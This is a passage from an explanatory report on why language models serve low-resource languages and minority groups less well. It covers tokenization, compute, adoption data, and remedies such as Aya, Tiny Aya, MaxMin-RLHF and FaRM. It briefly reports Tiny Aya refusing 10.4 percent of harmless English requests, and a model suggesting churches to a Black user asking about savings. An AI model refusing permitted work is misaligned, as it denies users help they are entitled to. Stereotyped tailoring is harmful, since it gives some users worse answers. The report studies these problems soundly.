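Splitting a language's text into more tokens does not seem to explain why models understand it less well. Da Silva and Eicher counted how many tokens 16 languages needed for the same paragraphs, relative to English. Languages that needed more tokens tended to have larger comprehension gaps, but the correlation was only 0.455 and could be due to chance (p = 0.077). It fell to 0.100 once the researchers accounted for how well-resourced each language was. Languages in non-Latin scripts generally needed more tokens, yet their gaps were no larger than those of other languages.

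This evidence can't rule out a moderate effect. It covers only sixteen languages, and the researchers counted tokens with one older OpenAI tokenizer rather than the tokenizers of the five models they tested.

The translation scores by Burkert and colleagues support the same conclusion for Tigrinya. OpenAI's tokenizer needs more than twice as many tokens as Google's for the same Tigrinya text, but GPT-5.4 at high reasoning scored 0.83 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.79.

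Mistral Medium 3.5 splits Khmer text into very many pieces and scored only 0.03 in Khmer without reasoning. But Mistral Large 3 scored 0.39, and Mistral's models appear to share a tokenizer, so heavy splitting can't fully explain the low score. A shortage of Khmer text could have caused both the heavy splitting and the poor translations.

### Weaker models have wider gaps

Computing power can partly make up for a shortage of data. Longpre and colleagues found that larger models can take on more languages before they get worse at each one. Letting a model reason for longer, which also uses more computing power, can help most in the languages where the model is weakest. The table gives some of the translation scores that Burkert and colleagues report.

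| Model | German | Khmer | Basque |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 4 31B (open) | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5-Nano | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| Nemotron 3 Super (open) | 0.84 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

A Basque speaker who can afford only a weaker model loses far more than a German speaker in the same position. The German speaker loses little. For example, the open model Gemma 4 31B does at least as well in German as GPT-5.5. *HealMed* similarly found smaller gaps between languages in closed models than in open ones.

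Better translation usually costs more. Across the 82 combinations of model and reasoning setting that Burkert and colleagues tested, the cost of running the translation test had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the score. Exceptions included Mistral Medium 3.5 at high reasoning, which cost the most (about $141) but scored only 0.56 on average.

Because the two problems interact, there is no single correct way to divide a performance gap between them. For example, the score is 0.91 for a German speaker who uses GPT-5.5 at high reasoning and 0.46 for a Basque speaker who uses GPT-5-Nano, a difference of 0.45. Changing from German to Basque first lowers the score by 0.16, and changing to GPT-5-Nano then lowers it by another 0.29, so language seems to account for about a third of the difference. Changing the model first lowers the score by only 0.05, and language then accounts for the other 0.40,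 or almost nine-tenths.

The result of a fixed-model test depends on which model the researcher chooses. A test of the best paid models will understate the gap for people who use free or small ones. Such users are probably more common in poorer countries, where many low-resource languages are spoken.

Unequal access to computing power also affects who can build models. A university might have a good collection of Fijian text and people to judge a model's answers, but if it could not pay to train the model, more data alone would not help.

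### AI use in countries with low-resource languages

If poor quality discourages people from using AI, people in countries whose main language has little digital text should use it less than people in similar countries. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Microsoft's estimates of AI use in 147 countries and territories. In 2025, 9.9 percent of working-age people used AI where the main language had little digital text, compared with 21.3 percent elsewhere.

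Most of this difference disappeared when the researchers accounted for income, electricity, internet access and age. About 2.1 percentage points remained (95 percent confidence interval 0.4 to 3.8). The paper calls this a shortfall of about 20 percent because it divides 2.1 by the actual level of use, which was about 10 percent. Relative to the 12.1 percent that the analysis predicts without a language disadvantage, the shortfall is 17 percent.

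Even this smaller difference is uncertain. Four statistical methods gave estimates from 1.7 to 2.3 points, and two of those estimates were not statistically distinguishable from zero. Few of the other countries resembled those with low-resource languages, so after weighting, the comparison group had an effective sample size of only about 21 countries.

Sorting countries by one dominant language is also crude. French is the official language of both Benin and Côte d'Ivoire, but the paper classifies Benin as a high-resource-language country and Côte d'Ivoire as a low-resource-language one. It classifies Fiji as high-resource, presumably because of English, so a Fijian speaker in Suva counts as having no language disadvantage. The researchers report that other ways of classifying countries gave similar or larger estimates.

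Microsoft (2026) estimates AI use from data on the use of its own products, adjusted for each country's devices, internet access and population. Errors in these adjustments could be largest in countries where few people use Microsoft's software. In March 2026, the United Arab Emirates ranked first in AI use, at 70.1 percent, although Arabic has far fewer web pages per speaker than most European languages. Most people in the Emirates are foreigners, and many of them work in English, so the country's figure is weak evidence of how well AI serves Arabic speakers.

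Misra and colleagues conclude that language is an independent barrier to using AI. This is consistent with their results, but they did not measure how well models worked in each country. Countries with low-resource languages may also differ in literacy, schooling or the kinds of jobs people do, and any of these could lower AI use.

### Which language people choose

People who have access to AI may still avoid using it in their own language. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) examined 686,722 conversations with Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot from April to September 2024, involving 54,841 users from 227 countries and territories. Everyone in the sample could use the same free product, so differences in subscription prices can't explain their choice of language.

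In Europe and the Americas, the share of users who wrote mainly in English was generally smaller than the share of the population who knew English, but in Africa, Asia and Oceania it was generally larger. Daepp and Slaughter also compared each language's use with 15 models' average scores on a translated knowledge test. Languages with scores below about 65 were rare in the conversations, and even Arabic appeared less than a hundredth as often as English. Above that level, languages with higher scores were generally used more.

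People may be switching to English because chatbots work better in it, but the pattern could also arise without switching. In many countries, people who know English are richer and better educated than average, so they may have been the first to try a chatbot. Students may write in English because their school teaches in it, and homework was the most common use in most countries. The study also left out anyone with fewer than five conversations, so it would miss people who tried their own language, got bad answers and gave up.

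The models of 2024 were also much weaker in low-resource languages than current ones, so people may now use those languages more.

### Could low use keep quality low?

Poor quality might also perpetuate itself. If a chatbot answers badly in Fijian, Fijian speakers may switch to English or stop using the chatbot. The developer then receives fewer Fijian prompts and ratings, so it improves the model less in Fijian than in other languages.

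This loop is plausible but still a hypothesis. The two studies of AI use are consistent with its first step, but neither shows that poor quality caused people to use AI less. The later steps have even less support. Outsiders don't know how much developers rely on feedback from ordinary users, and a developer can hire Fijian labellers or buy Fijian text even if few people use its product.

Any such loop is evidently too weak to stop progress, since newer models translate low-resource languages much better than older ones did. Misra and colleagues found that the difference in AI use they attribute to language did not change by a statistically significant amount between 2024 and 2025, although one year is too short to detect a slow effect.

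Daepp and Slaughter propose studying what happens when a company releases a model that is much better in some languages than its predecessor. If use then rose in those languages but not in others, the improvement in quality would be the likely reason. Testing the rest of the loop would require a developer's cooperation. The developer could train one version of a model with users' feedback in a low-resource language and another without it, then compare how much each improved.

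## Which remedies narrow the gaps, and what do they cost?

A remedy has to match the cause of the gap. More Khmer text won't help religious users if pooling everyone's feedback into one reward drops their preferences, and labellers who read Khmer can do little for a model that has barely learned the language. Who bears the burden also matters, because some remedies help the worst-served users at the developer's expense, while others make the model worse for everyone else.

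### Asking speakers to write examples

The most direct way to make up for missing data in a language is to ask its speakers to write some. Rolf and colleagues' formula suggests that a small group should supply a larger share of the data than its share of the population. Writing the data takes time. In one early project, 2,997 people from 110 countries spent a year writing and correcting 204,000 pairs of prompts and answers in 65 languages, or about 68 pairs each.

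In *Aya Model*, Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues (2024) used these pairs to fine-tune mT5, an existing Google model with 13 billion parameters. The pairs made up only about 0.1 percent of the 203 million training examples. Most of the others came from older research datasets, which the researchers turned into prompts and answers with templates. But 56 percent of the speakers' pairs were in lower-resource languages, compared with 14 percent of the examples in the largest older collection.

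In seven languages, people preferred Aya's answers to an earlier model's 75 percent of the time. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the speakers' own writing, because Aya was also trained on millions of translated examples and a cleaned-up version of the older data.

Example answers also can't replace pretraining. Some participants wrote in Wolof, a language of Senegal, but the researchers had to leave out the Wolof examples because mT5 had not been pretrained on the language.

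### Translated and synthetic examples

The AI company Cohere, whose research group led the Aya project, relied much more on machines for a later and smaller multilingual model. Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Aya*, describe a model with 3.35 billion parameters that they pretrained from scratch on 70 languages, this time including Wolof. They filled gaps in its fine-tuning data in three steps:

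1. They translated existing prompts into each language, using whichever of two translation models did better in that language.
2. For some prompts, another model removed signs of translation, replaced English-centred references with local ones, or made the task harder.
3. Three larger models answered the prompt in the target language, and one of them combined the best parts of the three answers.

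Near the end of pretraining, they also repeated their best text in all 70 languages. Repetition takes only computing time, but Longpre and colleagues found that it soon becomes less useful.

Post-training took less than a day on 16 Nvidia processors, but pretraining took 256 of them and 6 trillion tokens. Adapting an existing model can be far cheaper. In *Kakugo* (2026), Devine, Sanni and colleagues had a large model write prompts and translate examples in 54 low-resource languages, then trained a small model for each language. This improved translation, classification and question answering. The whole process cost less than $50 per language, which a community could easily pay without a developer's help.

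However, the large model must already be good at the language. Synthetic examples can pass its ability on to a smaller, cheaper model, but if the large model writes bad Fijian, the small one will learn it. The large model also makes up the local references in these examples, so they may not be what speakers would write.

Tiny Aya's developers also gave small languages more weight when training its tokenizer. They multiplied each language's share of the text by a weight for its group, made up of related languages that share a script, then scaled the results to sum to 1. Suppose two languages supply 90 and 10 percent of the text, and their groups have weights of 0.2 and 0.8. The products are 0.18 and 0.08, so the smaller language makes up 31 percent of the sample that determines the tokenizer's vocabulary. Tiny Aya needs fewer tokens than three similar models for scripts such as Khmer, Telugu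 and the Ge'ez script of Amharic, which makes it faster and cheaper to use in those languages.

### What Tiny Aya gained and lost

The table compares Tiny Aya with open models of similar size. All figures are percentages. The numbers in brackets are standard deviations across languages, so lower values mean more even performance. The safety column shows the share of safe replies to harmful prompts in whichever of ten languages each model did worst.

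| Model | Open-ended answers | Maths | Maths in African languages | Safety in worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Aya Global | 86.9 (6.2) | 52.8 (11.7) | 39.2 | 87.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 77.6 (24.9) | 55.4 (26.5) | 17.6 | 79.9 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 81.1 (18.3) | 62.5 (26.7) | 20.9 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.3 (30.2) | 60.9 (33.6) | 6.3 | 1.6 |

In maths, Tiny Aya was more than twice as accurate as Gemma in African languages but less accurate on average, so it must have done worse in the other languages taken together. Its results are therefore more even partly because they are weaker in those other languages. In translation, Tiny Aya also had mixed results, beating Gemma in 46 of 55 languages but falling behind in Thai and some high-resource European languages. This matters little to German speakers if they can use another model, but a company that wanted one small model for all its customers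 would have to choose which languages to favour.

The models differ in much besides their mixture of languages, so the comparison isn't a controlled experiment. The test of open-ended answers also used the languages that Tiny Aya supports, and some of the other models support far fewer. An AI judge scored these answers, and AI judges tend to be lenient in languages with less text. But the same judge gave the other models much lower scores in those languages, so leniency alone can't explain Tiny Aya's advantage.

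The safety results are the most useful to other developers. Salamanca and colleagues found that their models were safest in languages for which the fine-tuning data included safe example answers. Tiny Aya replied safely to 94 percent of the harmful Swahili prompts, while Qwen3 4B gave invalid replies to 91 percent of them. But Tiny Aya also refused 10.4 percent of harmless requests in English, compared with 3.6 percent for Gemma.

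The developers kept preference training to a minimum so that the model would not forget what it had learned. This may be one reason its grammar declined so little in post-training.

Tiny Aya still handles grammar much better in some languages than in others. Chen and Jumelet found that its pretrained version chose the correct sentence 97.6 percent of the time in the seven languages with the most text, but 62.1 percent of the time in the 36 with the least. Guessing would score 50 percent. The much larger Gemma 4 31B had a narrower gap, scoring 98.9 and 68.6 percent. Chen and Jumelet conclude that Tiny Aya remains heavily skewed towards high-resource languages, despite its developers' claims.

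This is slightly unfair to Tiny Aya, because many of the 101 languages in the test are not among its 70. The 36 with the least text include Gothic and Abkhaz, which Cohere did not set out to cover. But Tiny Aya also covers no Indigenous languages of the Americas, so it does not help speakers of Guarani or Quechua, two of the languages with the lowest translation scores. Even in countries whose languages it covers, it often answered questions about everyday local culture better in English.

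Cohere also released versions for different regions, which it made by fine-tuning models on regional data and then combining their parameters with those of the general model. On a 100-point scale of translation quality, this added an average of 5.5 points for South Asian languages and 1.7 for African ones. But the version for Africa and West Asia gave safe replies only 77.5 percent of the time in its worst language, compared with 87.0 percent for the general model.

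Cohere compressed Tiny Aya to about 2 gigabytes so that it could run on a phone without an internet connection. The compressed model generated 32 tokens per second on an iPhone 17 Pro and about 10 on an iPhone 13, which is four years older. Compression lowered the quality of open-ended answers by 1.4 points on average, and by more in languages with few web pages, so improving access this way can slightly widen the quality gap between languages.

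Small score gains in languages with little training data may be random variation. According to *Multilingual Knowledge Transfer under Data Constraints via Lexical Interventions* (2026), scores on one Igbo test moved by up to 16 points between consecutive saved versions of a model, while German scores moved by about 1 point. A developer who saved many versions and reported the best one could easily mistake a lucky Igbo score for an improvement.

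### Judgments in more languages and dialects

Collecting preference data in more languages requires people who can read those languages. Machine-translating English comparisons is cheaper, but Hong and colleagues found that reward models trained on the original English comparisons usually did better than those trained on translations, even at judging answers in the target language. A developer without native speakers may therefore do best to use the English data untranslated.

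Judgments by native speakers should help most with tone, politeness and local knowledge, which English-speaking labellers can't supply in any format. Zhang and colleagues recruited thousands of labellers for Community Alignment, so such judgments can be collected on a large scale. But they worked in five populous countries, where labellers are much easier to find than in Fiji.

For dialects, the work required depends on what the developer wants to change. Kou and colleagues had to add 60,000 comparisons before a small model used noticeably more dialect in its replies. If speakers wrote each preferred reply themselves, at five minutes per reply, that would take 5,000 hours. Many speakers don't want a chatbot to write in their dialect, so it might be wiser to ask them to judge replies to prompts in their dialect, since reward models make more mistakes on these.

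Some tasks need no labellers, because a program can check the result. Monjur and colleagues used such checks to improve two open models on their test websites, which work identically in English and four other languages. A correct series of clicks in English is therefore also correct in Amharic. They trained the models on 15 of the 75 text-based tasks for each of the six sites, in all five languages, for a total of 450 training tasks. At each step the model proposed eight actions, and each action earned a reward of 1 if it had the same effect as the correct one and 0 otherwise.

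On the remaining tasks, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B improved by about 5 percent on average. Every language improved, and the other four improved more than English did, so this remedy narrowed the gap. Training needed only two powerful processors, but native speakers first had to check the translated websites.

The researchers suggest that the models learned something about the languages as well as the websites. Lower scores may instead have simply left more room for improvement. The models practised on the same six sites used to test them, so they might improve less on others. A gain of this size also leaves most of the gap, since Llama's task completion rate had been 34.5 percentage points lower in Amharic than in English.

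### Maximising the lowest group's reward

Collecting more labels from a minority does little to help it if the developer pools those labels with everyone else's. Keeping a record of where labellers disagree and giving them more varied answers to choose from preserves more information about what the minority wants, but the developer still has to decide what the model should maximise.

MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, puts the worst-off group first. As Mukherjee and colleagues describe it, the developer sorts labellers into groups, either by known traits or by looking for clusters in their choices. The developer then fits a separate reward model to each group's comparisons and trains the language model to maximise

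the lowest value, over all groups, of (average reward for the group − β × D)

where β × D is the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

In the earlier example of the grieving user, a majority of 80 percent choose the secular reply nine times in ten, and the minority choose the religious one just as often. For each group, the two replies differ in reward by 2.20. Centring each group's scores on zero gives its preferred reply 1.1 and the other −1.1. A model that always gives the secular reply therefore scores 1.1 with the majority and −1.1 with the minority.

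If the starting model gives the two replies equally often, MaxMin-RLHF leaves it unchanged, because both groups get an average reward of 0 and any change would lower the reward of one group. People in both groups then get the reply they prefer 50 percent of the time. Under the pooled reward with a weak penalty, the figure was about 90 percent for the majority and 10 percent for the minority. Because the majority is four times as large as the minority, MaxMin-RLHF lowers the average over everyone from 74 to 50 percent.

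The result is much better if a compromise exists. Suppose both groups give a score of 0.8 to a reply that briefly mentions faith. With a weak penalty, the model would give that reply nearly every time. The minority's reward would rise from −1.1 to 0.8, and the majority's would fall only from 1.1 to 0.8. So whether MaxMin-RLHF mainly raises the worst-off group's reward or lowers everyone else's depends largely on which replies are available.

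It also depends on where each group's scale starts. Comparisons reveal only the differences between scores, so the developer could subtract 1 from all the minority's scores and still predict its choices equally well. But MaxMin-RLHF would then treat the minority as worse off and, with only the original two replies to choose from, would give the secular one 27 percent of the time. Mukherjee and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by restricting the form of the reward. This makes the scores mathematically comparable, but no set of comparisons can establish that a point of reward means as much to one group as to another.

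### Learning what groups have in common

MaxMin-RLHF works poorly for small minorities because it trains each reward model only on its own group's comparisons. The theoretical limit on a reward model's error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. If a minority supplies 100 of 10,000 comparisons, the part of that limit that depends on the amount of data is ten times as large as it would be with all 10,000.

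Different groups often want some of the same things, however. Mukherjee and colleagues' alternative, SharedRep-RLHF, learns a set of shared features from everyone's comparisons and then learns how much each group cares about each feature:

reward for a group = (weight 1 × feature 1) + … + (weight K × feature K)

Each group's weights add up to 1, so with two features the minority's own comparisons have to determine only one number. Everyone's comparisons help determine the features. The language model is still trained to maximise the reward of whichever group has the lowest.

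The researchers tested both methods on film reviews and school maths problems. In the maths test, the simulated majority mostly wanted short answers, while the minority mostly wanted answers that teach by asking guiding questions. The table gives the minority's average score. A model trained on both groups' true preferences, rather than on estimates from comparisons, scored 0.81 for reviews and 0.41 for maths.

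| Minority's share of data | Reviews: MaxMin | Reviews: SharedRep | Maths: MaxMin | Maths: SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

SharedRep-RLHF did better than MaxMin-RLHF whenever the minority supplied 10 percent of the data or less. In maths, MaxMin-RLHF did slightly better when the minority supplied 15 or 20 percent, perhaps because the minority then had enough data of its own and sharing features only made its preferences less distinct.

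MaxMin-RLHF's maths score was higher with a 1 percent minority than with a 5 or 10 percent one. The theory doesn't predict this, so results may vary a lot between training runs. The scores also cover only the minority, so they don't show how much the majority lost. And the preferences came from formulas instead of human labellers, which made them far more consistent than those of real people, who often disagree within a group and sometimes contradict themselves.

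Both methods also need enough data to identify the worst-off group. In Mukherjee and colleagues' analysis, the number of comparisons that guarantees this grows with the inverse fourth power of a measure of the distance between groups, so halving that distance can require 16 times as much data. The developer pays for this data, but labellers may also have to reveal which groups they belong to.

### Repairing a reward model

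In *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) tried to correct existing reward models. They first measured how often nine such models agreed with people's choices in PRISM. Depending on the model, agreement differed by 7.8 to 16.1 percentage points between the best-matched and worst-matched religious groups, and by 0.8 to 5.6 points between genders. Chance probably inflates the religious differences, because some of those groups are small.

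Their repair method, FaRM, uses answers to controversial questions that language models such as GPT-4o wrote while imitating members of different groups. The researchers selected pairs of answers that the reward model scored very differently, then trained it further to minimise

(1 − λ) × average of (score of one answer − score of the other)² + λ × (change in the model's parameters)²

A higher λ keeps the reward model closer to its original state. If λ were 0, the model could satisfy the formula perfectly by giving every answer the same score, which would make it useless.

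The table shows the results for two small reward models. The gap between groups is the difference in agreement between the best-matched and worst-matched groups, averaged over nine traits such as age and religion. The other rows give accuracy on a standard test in which the better answer is known.

| | Gemma 2B, before | After | Llama 3.2 3B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between groups (points) | 5.9 | 3.4 | 5.5 | 3.1 |
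| Chat | 94.4% | 88.8% | 91.6% | 81.8% |
| Difficult chat | 40.8% | 37.8% | 84.9% | 73.9% |
| Safety | 49.9% | 45.4% | 92.7% | 87.5% |
| Reasoning | 76.4% | 71.1% | 94.5% | 86.1% |

The gap shrank by more than 40 percent, but accuracy fell in every category. The Llama model's safety error rate rose from 7.3 to 12.5 percent, which would harm members of every group, including those the remedy was meant to help.

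Some of the apparent fairness could result from the lower accuracy. A reward model that chose at random would agree with every group half the time, so the gap would be zero. Li and colleagues report that agreement rose with FaRM for groups that the models had matched poorly, and that it may have fallen slightly for some well-matched groups, often majorities. They also tried several values of λ and reported the one that did best on the test data, so the benefit would probably be smaller on new test data.

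Equal scores make sense for two opinions on abortion, for example, but not when one of the two answers is factually wrong. The imitated answers could also be caricatures. Better answers would have to come from real members of each group, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that privacy and cost may make such data hard to get.

### Answers tailored to the user

A developer can avoid choosing between groups by giving them different answers. If the developer knew which group each grieving user belonged to, the chatbot could, 90 percent of the time, give users in both groups the reply they would choose.

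Usually the chatbot would have to guess a user's group from a name, a dialect or earlier chats. In the example, guessing with 80 percent accuracy in both groups does no better on average than giving everyone the secular reply. At 85 percent accuracy, the average match rises from 74 to 78 percent, but 41 percent of the users who get the religious reply are in the secular group and may reasonably feel stereotyped.

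Tailoring does the most damage when the user's identity is irrelevant to the question. For example, one model suggested churches to a Black user who had asked about saving money. If such suggestions replace better financial advice, tailoring to users' supposed preferences gives some of them worse answers than others.

Asking users about themselves is more accurate than guessing, but someone then has to store the answers. A record of a person's religion could be dangerous if it leaked in a country that persecutes religious minorities. The chatbot could instead ask what kind of reply the user wants, for example one that includes a religious perspective. That takes the user a moment and requires no profile, although the reply may still hint at the user's beliefs.

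Adapting a model to a user's language is safer than adapting it to their religion or ethnicity, because users already reveal their language in every prompt. Cohere's regional models adapt to languages without using any other information about the user. A developer would still have to avoid inferring where someone lives from their language, or a Spanish speaker in Texas could get an answer based on Spain's laws.

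A chatbot also doesn't need to imitate a user's dialect to understand it. Some speakers of African American English prefer replies in mainstream English, so the chatbot could reply that way unless the user asks for something else. This would take very little extra work if the model can already write the dialect on request.

### Would these remedies work on leading models?

Aya, Tiny Aya, the web agents and the repaired reward models all have 13 billion parameters or fewer, and Mukherjee and colleagues generated their reviews with a version of GPT-2, a 2019 model, so these experiments are weak evidence about the flagship models most people use. Leading developers may already use similar methods, but they disclose too little for outsiders to tell whether these methods explain the recent progress in low-resource languages.

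Some remedies may work better at that scale and others worse. A larger model has more capacity, so adding Wolof or Khmer should harm its German less. Better text in one language can also improve performance in others, as DatologyAI found. But a leading model has no stronger model to write its training examples, so it depends more on speakers of each language, or on tasks that a program can check. Making a model larger also doesn't reconcile people who want different answers. If no compromise suits both groups and the chatbot can't tell them apart, raising the minority's reward will still lower the majority's.
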